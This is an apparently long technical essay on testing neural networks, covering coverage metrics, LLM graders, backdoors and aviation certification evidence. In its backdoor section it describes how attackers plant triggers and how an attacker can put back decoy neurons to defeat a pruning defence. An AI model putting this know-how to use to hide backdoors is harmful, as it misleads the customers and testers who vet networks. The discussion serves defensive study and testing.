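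In one of their examples, a prompt asks for a function that averages the whole numbers from n to m, rounds the result and converts it to binary, and returns −1 if n is greater than m. Suppose the generated program leaves out the last rule. Two tests with n smaller than m run every line, so statement coverage is 100%, but prompt coverage is only two out of three because neither test checks the missing rule.

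To match tests with requirements automatically, Tambon and colleagues ask a language model whether a test is consistent with the prompt, and record its *surprise*, −log p, where p is the probability it gives to "yes". They then direct the model's attention layers to one requirement and measure again. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, for example, surprise falls from 0.69 to 0.22. If surprise falls far enough, they count the requirement as covered by the test. They set the cut-off using a small set of examples, and acknowledge that attention may not reflect how the model reasons.

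Among test sets of the same size, those with higher prompt coverage were more likely to detect faults. For sets of three tests on a collection of short programming problems, the chance of detection was 39 or 15 percentage points higher at 100% coverage than at 0%, depending on the model used to measure coverage. On a harder collection of contest problems, the difference was only 7 or 9 points.

In the same study, a language model wrote extra tests for 156 faulty programs whose faults the existing tests had missed. With the uncovered requirements marked in the prompt, the new tests detected 48.9% of the faults in the short problems and 57.4% in the contest problems. When the model was given the faulty program with its unexecuted lines marked, its tests detected 18.2% and 23.5%, respectively.

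Part of that difference probably comes from what the model was given, which is consistent with Hayhurst and colleagues' warning about writing tests from the code. On the short problems, tests written from the code made 54 of the 88 faulty programs behave differently from a correct one, but only 16 of those faults led to a valid failing test. A third group of tests, written from the prompt with no requirements marked, would show how much the coverage information contributes.

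The idea could extend to a chatbot, because its developer can write down rules such as "do not give a dose without asking the patient's age" and count how many of them the tests check. Tambon and colleagues did not try this. A person can match tests to rules by hand if the list is short, and the result is easier to act on than a list of neurons. This method covers only the rules that someone thought to write, so it can't reveal unintended behaviour.

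### Grading open-ended answers

Accuracy is also harder to measure for language models. If a test asks for the capital of France, a program can compare the answer with the label "Paris", but a request to summarise a report has many good answers, so there is no single label to compare with.

One solution is to compare the answer's wording with a reference answer's. BLEU, the score that Ren and colleagues used for translation and summarising, counts how many short sequences of words the two share. But similar wording is a poor guide to correctness. Suppose the reference is "The patient should not take aspirin". The answer "The patient should take aspirin" means the opposite, even though every word in it appears in the reference. "Avoid aspirin" is correct but has only one word in common with the reference.

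Many evaluations now use another language model as the grader. Li, Wu and colleagues, for example, had GPT-4-Turbo compare their models' answers with baseline answers it had written itself, and pick the better one. They also reported win rates corrected for answer length, and the correction can change the ranking. A model trained on one synthetic dataset won 6.65% of its comparisons, against 5.18% for a model trained on a human-annotated dataset, but the corrected figures were 5.98% and 7.21%. A win rate also depends on the opponent, and it doesn't measure how many answers were correct.

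If a grader marks each answer right or wrong, testers can estimate how its errors distort the score. Suppose the model's true accuracy is a, and the grader accepts a share s of the correct answers and a share f of the wrong ones. The measured accuracy is then

m = a × s + (1 − a) × f

With a true accuracy of 80%, a grader that accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones gives 0.76 + 0.02 = 78%. Testers can estimate s and f by having people grade a random sample of the same answers, and then solve for the true accuracy:

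a = (m − f) / (s − f)

Here that is (0.78 − 0.10)/0.85 = 80%. The confidence interval widens because testers also have to divide its width by 0.85 and because s and f are estimates.

The team has to repeat the human grading for each new model. Suppose the next version is no more accurate, but its wrong answers are more convincing, and the grader now accepts 30% of them. The measured accuracy rises from 78% to 82%, and the team mistakes this for a real improvement.

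## Reading high and low values together

Accuracy and coverage can each be high or low, and each of the four combinations has more than one possible explanation. This is easiest to see in a network small enough to work out by hand, where the true accuracy is known and only the test set changes.

### Four test sets for one network

Suppose a network decides whether a vehicle should stop. It takes two inputs between 0 and 1: a, the strength of the evidence for an obstacle ahead, and b, the amount of glare. The right answer is "stop" when a exceeds 0.5 and "go" otherwise, whatever the glare. The network has three hidden neurons:

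h1 = max(0, a − 0.5)

h2 = max(0, 0.5 − a)

h3 = max(0, b − 0.9)

The network outputs "stop" if the score h1 − h2 − 10 × h3 is positive. Since h1 − h2 always equals a − 0.5, the first two neurons would give the right answer on their own. h3 causes the fault by pushing the output towards "go" in strong glare.

| Input (a, b) | h1, h2, h3 | Score | Output | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.3) | 0.3, 0, 0 | 0.3 | stop | stop |
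| (0.2, 0.3) | 0, 0.3, 0 | −0.3 | go | go |
| (0.2, 1.0) | 0, 0.3, 0.1 | −1.3 | go | go |
| (0.9, 1.0) | 0.4, 0, 0.1 | −0.6 | go | stop |
| (0.8, 1.0) | 0.3, 0, 0.1 | −0.7 | go | stop |

Four test sets made from these inputs produce all four combinations. Coverage here is plain neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.

| Test set | Inputs | Accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, 0.3), (0.2, 0.3) | 2/2 = 100% | 2/3 |
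| B | A and (0.2, 1.0) | 3/3 = 100% | 3/3 |
| C | (0.9, 1.0), (0.8, 1.0) | 0/2 = 0% | 2/3 |
| D | C and (0.2, 0.3) | 1/3 = 33% | 3/3 |

If a and b are independent and every value is equally likely, the true error rate is the area of the region where the network fails. It fails when a is above 0.5 and a − 0.5 is no greater than 10 × (b − 0.9). As b rises from 0.9 to 0.95, the width of the range of a that causes errors grows steadily from 0 to 0.5, forming a triangle with area ½ × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0125. From 0.95 to 1, every a above 0.5 causes an error, which adds 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. The total is 0.0375, so the true accuracy is 96.25%. The two test sets with full coverage gave estimates of 100% and 33%.

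### High accuracy with low coverage

A tester who runs set A can conclude that the network handles those two inputs and that h3 has not been active. There are three competing explanations for the quiet neuron, and each would give exactly the same two figures:

- The tests have missed some behaviour. This is the true explanation here.
- The neuron is spare. If its weight in the score were 0 instead of −10, it would never affect an answer.
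- The task is narrow. If the vehicle only worked in a warehouse where glare never exceeded 0.8, h3 would never activate and the network would always be right.

Deleting h3 and measuring accuracy on set A again can't show whether the network needs h3, because h3 output zero on every test and so contributed nothing to any answer. In this network, deleting h3 would happen to repair the fault. If h3 had detected a rare kind of obstacle, deleting it would have done damage, and accuracy on set A would still have been 100%.

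Looking for training inputs that activate the neuron is more informative, since they show what the test set lacks. If there are none, the tester can try to prove that no valid input activates it. *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (2021) calls a neuron *stably inactive* if it outputs zero for every valid input, and describes how an optimisation program can check this by finding the highest sum the neuron can receive. For h3, the sum is b − 0.9. Its highest value is 0.1 on the open road, so the neuron can activate there, but −0.1 in the warehouse, where engineers can remove the neuron without changing any answer. The result depends on which inputs count as valid, and running this check on every neuron in a large network takes too long.

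TinyTaxiNet, a network that estimates an aircraft's position relative to the centre line of a runway, is a real example of this combination. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* gives its average error as 1.44 for distance from the line and 2.75 for heading, which a user might well find acceptable. But its 7,386 test images covered only 67.65% of its neurons, even with a threshold of 0. Judging by the percentages at different thresholds, that is probably 23 of 34 neurons. The paper suggests that the simulated test images may not have exercised the network enough. That is plausible, but the figures are equally consistent with the network having more neurons than it needs. With only 11 neurons uncovered, an engineer could examine each one.

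In another experiment from the same paper, the cause was known. The researchers tested a digit network on 800 images of a single digit, and then on 800 images that included all ten digits. Accuracy was 97.0% on the first set and 96.6% on the second, so it did not reveal that the first set left out nine of the ten digits. Coverage was higher on the ten-digit set for 11 of the 14 criteria and settings. For the other three, including neuron coverage with a threshold of 0, the scores were the same on both sets.

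In language models, a neuron that is inactive on one input is usually not redundant. *Sharing Matters* (2024) found that fewer than 10% of inactive neurons stayed inactive across all the examples of a task that tests factual knowledge, and advises caution about removing them. But *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) found that in some layers of a 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of the neurons never activated on a large and diverse collection of text. Either nothing can activate these neurons, or they respond to patterns too rare to have appeared in the collection. Low coverage has the same two possible explanations, and a larger test set can help distinguish them but can't do so conclusively.

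### Backdoors and quiet neurons

The most worrying explanation for a neuron that stays inactive during testing is that it belongs to a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that an attacker has trained into the network. The input feature that sets off this behaviour is called a *trigger*. A customer who downloads a network or pays an outside firm to train one will usually accept it if its accuracy is high enough.

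*BadNets* (2017) shows that a network can classify ordinary images accurately and still fail on images that carry an attacker's mark. The attack adds copies of training images of digits, each with a small bright mark in the corner and labeled as the next digit up. The resulting network got 0.48% of ordinary images wrong, compared with 0.50% for a network trained without these copies. With the mark present, it gave the attacker's answer more than 99% of the time. A network for traffic signs, attacked in the same way, misclassified more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when they carried a trigger the size of a Post-it note.

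Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) examined the neurons inside such networks in *Fine-Pruning*. One network recognised faces with 97.8% accuracy, but identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as a person chosen by the attacker, with a 100% success rate. Some neurons in its last convolutional layer were inactive on ordinary faces and active on faces with the sunglasses. Like set A, a test set of ordinary faces would give high accuracy but leave some neurons unexercised.

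This suggested a defence in which ordinary inputs are run through the network and neurons are then removed in order of average activation, starting with the lowest. The early removals affected neither accuracy nor the backdoor. Later removals disabled the backdoor, and only after that did accuracy begin to fall. In networks that recognise faces, spoken digits and traffic signs, the backdoor's success rate dropped sharply once 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons were gone, while accuracy stayed close to its original level. When Liu and colleagues stopped at a 4% loss of accuracy, the success rate had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for spoken digits and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

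But a backdoor doesn't need quiet neurons. Liu and colleagues showed this themselves with an attack designed to defeat their defence:

1. The attacker trains an honest network and removes its quiet neurons.
2. The attacker retrains the smaller network on data with the trigger, so that the remaining neurons have to learn both the ordinary task and the backdoor.
3. The attacker puts the removed neurons back as decoys, with their biases lowered to keep them quiet.

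In that case, a defender who removes quiet neurons removes only decoys. In the face network, the backdoor kept working until accuracy on ordinary faces had fallen below 23%. A ReLU neuron can also carry the trigger in how strongly it activates, which coverage with a single threshold can't detect. Brief retraining on clean data after the removals eliminated this backdoor in the face and speech networks, but in the traffic-sign network the backdoor still succeeded 37% of the time.

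Later experiments found the same mixing in backdoors not designed to evade the defence. In *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems* (2019), removing the least-used neurons from a network that detects attacks on computers did not remove the backdoor. Most neurons responded to both the trigger and ordinary traffic. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) tested removal followed by retraining against six backdoors in a photograph classifier, using only 500 clean images. The backdoors' success rates fell from between 93% and 100% to between 0.32% and 65.39%.

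Wu and Wang's own method looks for sensitive neurons instead of inactive ones by making small changes to the neurons' weights and biases, chosen to cause as many errors as possible on clean images. Under these changes, a network with a backdoor tends to give the answer the attacker wanted even without the trigger. After they removed the most sensitive neurons, all six attack success rates were below 4%, and accuracy had fallen by 1.5 percentage points on average. For anyone vetting a network from an untrusted source, looking for sensitive neurons seems a better use of time than listing inactive ones.

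In language models the overlap may be considerable. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters in which three Latin words switch the output from English to French or German. The study ranked the models' *attention heads*, the units within an attention layer, by their effect on the output. Of the ten heads that mattered most for the trigger, three to six were also among the ten that mattered most for ordinary text in the target language, whereas chance would produce almost no overlap. This backdoor is harmless and triggers something the model already does, so some overlap is expected. The paper leaves open whether harmful backdoors work the same way.

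### High accuracy with high coverage

Set B's results, 100% accuracy and 3/3 coverage, are the most reassuring of the four, but the set still misses the fault. It activates h3 only once, in a scene where the right answer is "go", so h3's push towards "go" does no harm. The network fails only when h1 and h3 are active together. Ten thousand tests with glare only in scenes without an obstacle would give the same results.

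The tester may conclude that the tests activated every neuron and that the network is accurate on inputs like these. Either the network is sound, or its errors depend on combinations and amounts of activation that the tests didn't include. To distinguish these cases, the tester needs more inputs that activate each neuron, with everything else varied. A random input with b above 0.9 exposes the fault 37.5% of the time, so one such test will probably miss it. Seven such tests have about a 96% chance of finding it (1 − 0.625⁷).

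In one real example, Pei and colleagues tested three PDF networks with DeepXplore. The networks' test set of 5,000 malicious and 5,000 harmless files covered every neuron. Accuracy was 96.15%, 96.25% and 96.47%, so the networks misclassified about 385, 375 and 353 of these files despite full coverage.

DeepXplore's altered files produced between 789 and 1,253 disagreements for each network, so there were more errors to find. In one case, the search raised a malicious file's size from 1 to 34 and its count of actions from 0 to 21, among other changes, and the file passed as harmless. Reaching 100% coverage therefore doesn't mean that testing is finished. The disagreement counts are not failure rates, though, because the tool searches for disagreements and ordinary files would cause far fewer.

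A backdoor can also produce this combination. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* describes a digit network trained on 60,000 images, 600 of which had a white square added in the corner and were labeled as sevens. The network's accuracy was 98.63% on ordinary test images but 10.38% on images with the square, about what it would get by answering "7" every time. Yet a set of 1,000 ordinary images already covered 100% of its neurons at a threshold of 0, so there was no uncovered neuron to investigate.

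This doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues' result, because they ranked neurons by average activation. A neuron that responds weakly to only one image in a thousand has an average close to zero but still counts as covered. When the researchers replaced up to a tenth of the 1,000 images with triggered ones, neuron coverage hardly changed at any threshold, but k-multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage rose. These increases are of limited help to a customer who doesn't know the trigger and so has no triggered images to add.

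### Low accuracy with high coverage

Set D activates every neuron, and the network gets one answer out of three right. The tester has found errors, but whether the network is poor depends on how common such inputs are, because a low score can come from a bad model or from a test set filled with hard cases.

Set D's 33% accuracy came mostly from the choice of tests. Scenes with both an obstacle and strong glare make up 0.5 × 0.1 = 5% of all inputs but two-thirds of the tests. Weighting the results by how common each kind of scene is gives 0.95 × 100% + 0.05 × 0% = 95%, close to the true 96.25%. This estimate depends heavily on a single test, which represents 95% of the inputs. The fault still needs fixing, because the network drives on when it should stop.

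If nobody knows how common each kind of input is, another model's accuracy on the same inputs can serve as a check. ResNet20, from the same overview, classified only 68.7% of the ordinary CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, with 100% neuron coverage at thresholds of 0 and 0.2. Wu and Wang's ResNet-18 networks scored about 94% on CIFAR-10, even with backdoors in them. The photographs are therefore not too hard, and the low accuracy must come from that ResNet20 or its training.

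In the opposite case, a network does well on ordinary inputs and badly on altered ones. One digit network in the overview scored 97.87% on ordinary images and 28.37% on adversarial ones. Reporting only the second figure would make a competent network look useless. The team should keep the hard inputs, report their results separately, and measure overall accuracy on a random sample.

High coverage can even result from poor performance. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) describes an experiment by Trujillo and colleagues on programs that learn by trial and error to drive a car up a hill in a simple game. High neuron coverage was not associated with high rewards. A program that explored too much could reach maximum coverage by trying actions that did nothing to get the car up the hill, so its coverage was not evidence of skill.

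### Low accuracy with low coverage

The network gets both inputs in set C wrong, and h2 is never active. If the labels are right, both failures are real even though coverage is incomplete. But the tester can't use them to estimate accuracy in general or to draw conclusions about scenes where the right answer is "go".

This combination can result from a narrow set of hard inputs, as it does here, from a network that has learned very little, or from a broken test. For example, if a software error replaced every input with zeros, only h2 would be active, coverage would be 1/3, and the network would output "go" every time. Its accuracy would then be the share of tests whose right answer was "go". Running some training examples that the network is known to answer correctly is a quick way to rule out such an error.

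The next step is to add ordinary inputs. Combining sets A and C gives an accuracy of 2/4 and a coverage of 3/3, and both failures have strong glare. The tester can then change one variable at a time. With a fixed at 0.8, the network outputs "stop" at b = 0.92, where the score is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, and "go" at b = 0.94, where it is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1. These two results locate the fault much more precisely than the accuracy or coverage figure does.

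The activations also give a clue to the cause, since h3 is the only neuron active in set C and inactive in set A. But in a large network, thousands of neurons may differ between the failures and the successes, and most will have nothing to do with the cause. The neuron responsible may also be active when the answer is right, as in set B.

### Why "high" coverage has no fixed meaning

An accuracy of 96% means four wrong answers in every hundred tests, whatever the network. A coverage of 96% has no such translation. It depends on the definition of an active neuron and on how the engineers built the network, as four networks from the overview show. Each figure is for the standard test set:

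| Network | Accuracy | Coverage, threshold 0 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 90.6% | 100% | 31.0% | 23.8% |
| LeNet-4 | 89.9% | 90.6% | 63.8% | 59.4% |
| LeNet-5 | 92.8% | 96.1% | 74.0% | 67.1% |
| ResNet20 | 68.7% | 100% | 99.2% | 14.0% |

On the same digits, LeNet-1 has the highest coverage of the three LeNets at a threshold of 0 and the lowest at 0.75. ResNet20's coverage drops from almost complete to 14% between two thresholds that researchers commonly use.

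*DeepGauge* points out that when outputs are scaled, a fixed threshold may not mean the same thing for every input. In the three-neuron network, h3 outputs 0.1 for both (0.8, 1.0) and (0.9, 1.0). Scaling turns this into 0.33 for the first input and 0.25 for the second, because h1 is larger for the second. With a threshold of 0.3, h3 therefore counts as activated for the first input but not for the second, even though its unscaled output is the same.

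*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* nevertheless suggests that developers can use coverage to choose between models for the same task, favouring the one that scores high on most criteria. Pei and colleagues' figures give this only weak support. Their 10,000 digit images covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of three LeNets, whose accuracies were 98.33%, 98.59% and 98.96%. Coverage and accuracy rose together, but three networks are few, and the table above shows how easily such an order changes. It gives 23.8% for a LeNet-1, compared with Pei and colleagues' 57.7% on the same images and at the same threshold. The two networks had different weights, and the researchers seem to have counted different sets of neurons, since Pei and colleagues list 52 and the table's percentages fit 42.

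A more basic objection, which no choice of threshold can remove, is that coverage can change when the network's behavior does not. Suppose an engineer replaces h3 with ten identical copies and gives each a weight of −1 instead of −10. The network's output is the same for every input, but set A now covers 2 of 12 neurons, or 17%. If the engineer instead replaces h1 with ten copies, each with a weight of 0.1, set A covers 11 of 12, or 92%. The two networks behave identically and have had identical tests, so their coverage differs only because they contain different numbers of copies of each neuron.

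The same problem affects successive versions of one model. If engineers remove h3 to make the network smaller, set A's coverage rises from 2/3 to 2/2 even though the tests are the same.

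## Setting the evidence required for safety

A rule requiring 95% neuron coverage of every safety-related network would be hard for one network to meet and trivial for another. Standards bodies have published definitions of coverage but have not solved this problem. Aviation regulators ask mainly about data and performance.

### Coverage in testing standards

The ISO/IEC technical report *Software and systems engineering* (TR 29119-11, 2020) lists six coverage measures for neural networks. Neuron coverage counts neurons with an activation above zero, and threshold coverage counts those with an activation above a chosen value between 0 and 1. Sign change coverage counts neurons that have both positive and negative activations over the test set, with zero treated as negative. Value change coverage counts neurons whose activation varies by more than a chosen amount. The other two measures are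 sign-sign coverage and layer coverage.

The definitions don't suit every network. A sigmoid neuron's output always lies between 0 and 1, so the neuron counts as covered on any input and can never change sign. Johner Institute, a consultancy for makers of medical devices, criticises the above-zero rule for this reason. The ISO/IEC report also defines sign-sign coverage differently from Sun and colleagues. It requires that only one neuron in the next layer changes sign, while their definition requires that only one neuron in the earlier layer does. In the example from the section on neuron coverage, two neurons in the next layer switched, so that pair of inputs would meet Sun and colleagues' definition but not the report's.

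A technical report describes the state of the art and sets no requirements. This report discusses the measures' effectiveness in less than a page. The Johner Institute complains that it doesn't explain how valid the measures are for different inputs and network designs, and advises auditors of medical devices not to ask for the report.

The newer ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), does contain requirements. Testers following it list the risks, estimate how likely and severe each one is, and choose tests to address them. It has a clause of at most two pages on specialist coverage measures, which are only one possible response to a risk. Others include reviewing the data and testing the model separately from the rest of the system.

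Dussa-Zieger, Reid and colleagues (2026) write in *Certified Tester AI Testing Syllabus* that coverage can reveal untested areas of a model and help testers design further inputs. They set no coverage target, and they add that coverage doesn't guarantee good performance on new inputs, because a network can learn misleading patterns and have the right neurons active for the wrong reasons.

### What EASA asks for

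The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) bases its requirements on *learning assurance*, which is planned work to show that a team has found and corrected the errors in a learning process and that the model performs well enough, including on new and disturbed inputs. A 2024 EASA concept paper divides this work into numbered objectives.

Applicants start with the *operational design domain*, the stated conditions under which the system is meant to work. Under objective DA-03, they define its parameters, such as the brightness of a camera image or the blur that vibration causes. Each parameter has a range, which can depend on another parameter. Applicants can make the model's range narrower than that of the whole system, for instance if the model performs poorly in bad weather. Under objective DA-07, experts check that the parameters and ranges are correct and complete.

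Under Objective DA-04, applicants then set requirements for the data, including their completeness and representativeness. A data set with three night landings among 10,000 may be representative if night landings are that rare, but three examples are too few to cover night flying completely. Applicants must also state how independent the test data are from the training data. EASA expects strict separation for more critical functions but may accept some overlap for less critical ones.

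For the trained model, Bezzecchi and colleagues describe objective LM-04 as a demand for "quantifiable generalization bounds". Such a bound limits how much worse a model can do on new inputs than on the ones already measured. With n independent test inputs, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives, at 95% confidence,

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln 20 / 2n)

For 10,000 inputs, the added term is 1.2 percentage points. That is adequate for many advisory functions but far too loose to show that failures are rarer than one in a million. Applicants must also show that the model tolerates noise and small changes to its inputs. None of the objectives Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise is a target for neuron coverage.

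These demands are still changing. EASA proposed its first AI regulations in November 2025, and public comments closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA issued a new concept paper that extends the work to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and to more highly automated systems.

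### What the FAA asks for

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has worked from individual projects instead of writing general guidance first. In meetings with industry, it described six characteristics of a trained model. Bezzecchi and colleagues list them, and the examples here are invented for a network that recommends a cruising altitude:

| Characteristic | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
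| Precision | Agreement with the expected outputs in the data | Average difference of 200 feet |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside and outside the intended conditions | Output for an aircraft above its maximum weight |
| Expected error | Statistical estimate of the error in use | 250 feet on new flights |
| Level of confidence | Statistical assessment of how good the output is | 95% confidence that the average error is below 300 feet |
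| Sensitivity | Change in output when an input changes slightly | 150 feet lower for 1% more weight |
| Data completeness | Data for the whole range of valid inputs | Flights at every permitted weight and temperature |

The FAA expects applicants to write requirements for each characteristic and show that the deployed system meets them. The six characteristics concern inputs, outputs and data, not activations.

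The FAA defines unintended behaviour as the model's output for inputs outside the operational design domain. In ordinary software, the term is broader and covers anything that isn't in the requirements. If a sticker on a runway sign triggered a backdoor in normal conditions, the result would be an error within the model's intended behaviour by the FAA's definition. An applicant who looked for unintended behaviour only outside the domain could miss it.

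### The Recommended Cruise Level network

Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function suggests efficient altitudes to pilots. It uses a small neural network to replace an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins chose the function as a trial because the pilot makes the decision, which put the function at Level D, the lowest level at which a failure has any effect on safety.

Collins gave the FAA a white paper describing the network's design and operational design domain, its training data and procedure, and test results that compared the trained model with its requirements for accuracy and reliability. The two sides then agreed on how such evidence could satisfy the existing rules, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an approved *issue paper*, a document it uses to settle new certification questions. The network was only one component of a larger system, but this did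 not reduce the level of assurance required for it.

Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, don't mention neuron coverage among the evidence. This is still a weak precedent for leaving it out of the evidence for more critical systems, since the aviation rules described in the first section don't require code coverage at Level D either. The network was also unusually easy to test because the old algorithm could presumably calculate the right answer for any number of test inputs, whereas a team with a camera network has to pay people to label images.

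### The draft aviation standard

A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering standards body, has been writing a standard that both regulators could accept, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides on the seventh draft, gives a planned publication date of June 2026. That date has passed, and EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* page now lists the document as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

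The first edition will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before release. Developers can't use it for functions above Level C. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has not yet agreed on Levels A and B, where the consequences of failure are worst.

The committee's position on coverage is not final until it publishes the standard. The slides describe an approach based on performance and acceptable error, and their text doesn't mention neuron coverage. The committee can't avoid the question of coverage as easily as Collins could, because Level C software normally needs statement coverage. The FAA has a different concern, that the draft concentrates on how developers build a model and includes too little on testing the model they deploy.

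### From hazards to failure limits

A team still has to turn these general demands into numbers. Suppose a warehouse operator wants to use driverless carts, each with a neural network that uses camera images to report whether a person is in the cart's path. A separate laser scanner stops the cart if something gets very close. The carts are meant to run in indoor aisles, at up to 2 metres per second and within a stated range of lighting.

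The team starts with the harm that a wrong output could cause. For each hazard, it estimates how often the network could make the error and how often the error would lead to harm. The operator, the safety authority and the people who work near the carts must settle how much harm is acceptable, because no test can answer that. The limit is then

highest error rate = accepted harm per year / (opportunities per year × share of errors that cause harm)

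| Hazard | Opportunities per year | Share of errors that cause harm | Accepted harm per year | Highest error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network misses a person and the cart hits them | 100,000 encounters | 1% | 0.1 collisions | 1 in 10,000 |
| Network reports a person who isn't there and the cart brakes and drops its load | 2,000,000 clear aisles | 0.5% | 10 dropped loads | 1 in 1,000 |

The 1% in the first row is the share of missed people whom the scanner also fails to detect in time. Without the scanner, every miss would cause a collision, and the limit would be one miss in a million. The team has to measure the scanner on people the network misses, rather than use its general failure rate, because a person crouching behind a pallet may be hard for both the network and the scanner to detect. If the scanner failed in 10% of those cases, the limit would fall to one miss in 100,000.

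### How many tests to run

The team needs about 30,000 random encounters without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the network misses fewer than one person in 10,000. This follows from the rule for failure-free tests in the section on accuracy. The encounters must be separate, not frames from the same video.

A failure-free test is the cheapest plan, but it often rejects good networks. If the true miss rate is one in 20,000, which is twice as good as required, the team can expect 1.5 misses in 30,000 encounters and has only a 22% chance of seeing none. A plan that allows a miss or two needs more tests but treats good networks more fairly:

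| Misses allowed | Encounters needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 20,000 | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 47,500 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 39% | 97% |

The team should choose the plan before testing starts. If it plans for 30,000 encounters but extends the test to 47,500 after seeing one miss, a network exactly at the limit would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Unless the network is much better than the limit, the team will probably have to improve it and start again.

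In this example, the team allows one miss. To show that false alarms are within the limit of one in 1,000, the team needs to test at least 3,000 clear aisles without an error.

### Minimum samples for each condition

A random sample of 47,500 encounters will contain few examples of rare conditions. The team decides that the miss rate must also stay below one in 1,000 in every listed condition, which takes at least 3,000 tests without a miss in each:

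| Condition | Share of encounters | Number in the random sample | Extra tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright, good light | 80% | 38,000 | 0 |
| Upright, dim light | 15% | 7,125 | 0 |
| Partly hidden | 4% | 1,900 | 1,100 |
| Crouching | 1% | 475 | 2,525 |

Without the extra tests, finding no misses among 475 crouching people would still be consistent with a miss rate of about one in 160. The extra tests bring the total to 51,125 encounters. A single miss in either of the two smallest groups would raise the number of encounters needed in that group to about 4,750, so the team may want to collect more from the start. It should exclude the extra tests from the overall miss rate or weight them, as in stratified sampling.

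The separate limits also raise the chance of a mistake. With four conditions at 95% confidence each, the chance that at least one conclusion is wrong could approach 20%. To have 95% confidence in all four conclusions together, the team would need 98.75% confidence in each, which takes about 4,400 tests per condition without a miss. A real plan would also test combinations of conditions, such as someone crouching in dim light.

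### Testing robustness

The team now measures how bad the camera images can get in normal use. It records the blur on a cart at full speed, the dirt on a lens just before cleaning and the lowest permitted lighting. It applies each effect to 3,000 images of different people whom the network detects correctly. The altered images need no new labels.

Suppose the worst blur makes the network miss 12 of the 3,000 people, or 0.4%. If that much blur occurs in 1% of encounters, it adds about 0.4 misses per 10,000 encounters. That might fit within the overall limit, but 0.4% is four times the limit for a single condition. The team can retrain the network, install a better camera mount or lower the top speed. Lowering the speed narrows the operational design domain, which EASA permits, and may be the quickest fix.

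Adversarial examples belong in this step only if somebody might want to fool the carts, in which case the list of hazards should already include deliberate interference. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, a draft standard on statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, may soon give testers more guidance on choosing such tests.

### Checking the tests with deliberate faults

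To check whether the tests would catch a bad network, the team makes 20 faulty versions of its network, for example by mislabelling part of the training data or leaving out one kind of image. It then runs the whole release test on each version. Under the usual mutation score, a faulty version counts as detected if it gives at least one wrong answer. The team counts a version as detected only if it exceeds one of the failure limits, because that is what would stop a release.

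Suppose the tests reject 18 of the 20 networks. One of the two that pass behaves just like the original network. The team trained the other without images of people on ladders, and it passes because the test recordings contain no ladders either. The team should record people on ladders, add that condition to the list and run the tests again.

### Monitoring in use

The test results hold only while the warehouse resembles the one in the recordings. The carts therefore need a monitor that checks for conditions outside the stated range, such as a dark aisle or a dirty lens, and slows or stops the carts when it finds them. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) assesses *run-time assurance*, a more general form of this idea in which a monitor can hand control to a simpler and more trusted system. It recommends more research on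 real-time monitoring.

The scanner also lets the team count the network's misses without labelling anything, because each time it stops a cart for a person the network had not reported, the network has missed someone. At the limit of one in 10,000, the fleet would have about ten misses a year. The chance of four or more in a given month would be only about 1%, so four is a reasonable trigger for an investigation. The count leaves out people whom both devices failed to detect. Staff must look for those by reviewing accidents and near misses and labelling a random sample of recordings.

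TS 42119-2 treats repeating the original model tests after release as essential. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues advise treating a retrained network as a new system and testing it again. If the team used the old misses for training, it also needs new test encounters.

### Resolving inactive neurons

The team can now use coverage as a final search for gaps, as aviation engineers do with code coverage. Suppose the cart's network has 5,000 neurons, counting each convolutional channel as one, and 60 of them stay at zero throughout the 51,125 tests, so coverage is 98.8%. The team looks for training images that activate each of the 60 neurons. If it finds none for a neuron, it tries to prove that no valid input can activate that neuron.

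| Finding | Neurons | Explanation | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active on images of people in wheelchairs | 25 | Missing test | Record such encounters and test them |
| Active on images of snow and rain | 13 | Outside the intended conditions | Check that the monitor stops carts outdoors |
| Proved inactive for every valid input | 15 | Spare | Delete |
| No activating image, and no proof | 7 | Unknown | Delete if possible, or record as unresolved |

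The first row alone would justify the exercise. If no wheelchair user visited the warehouse while the team was recording, neither the random sample nor the list of conditions would include one, and the network could endanger the first wheelchair user who visited later.

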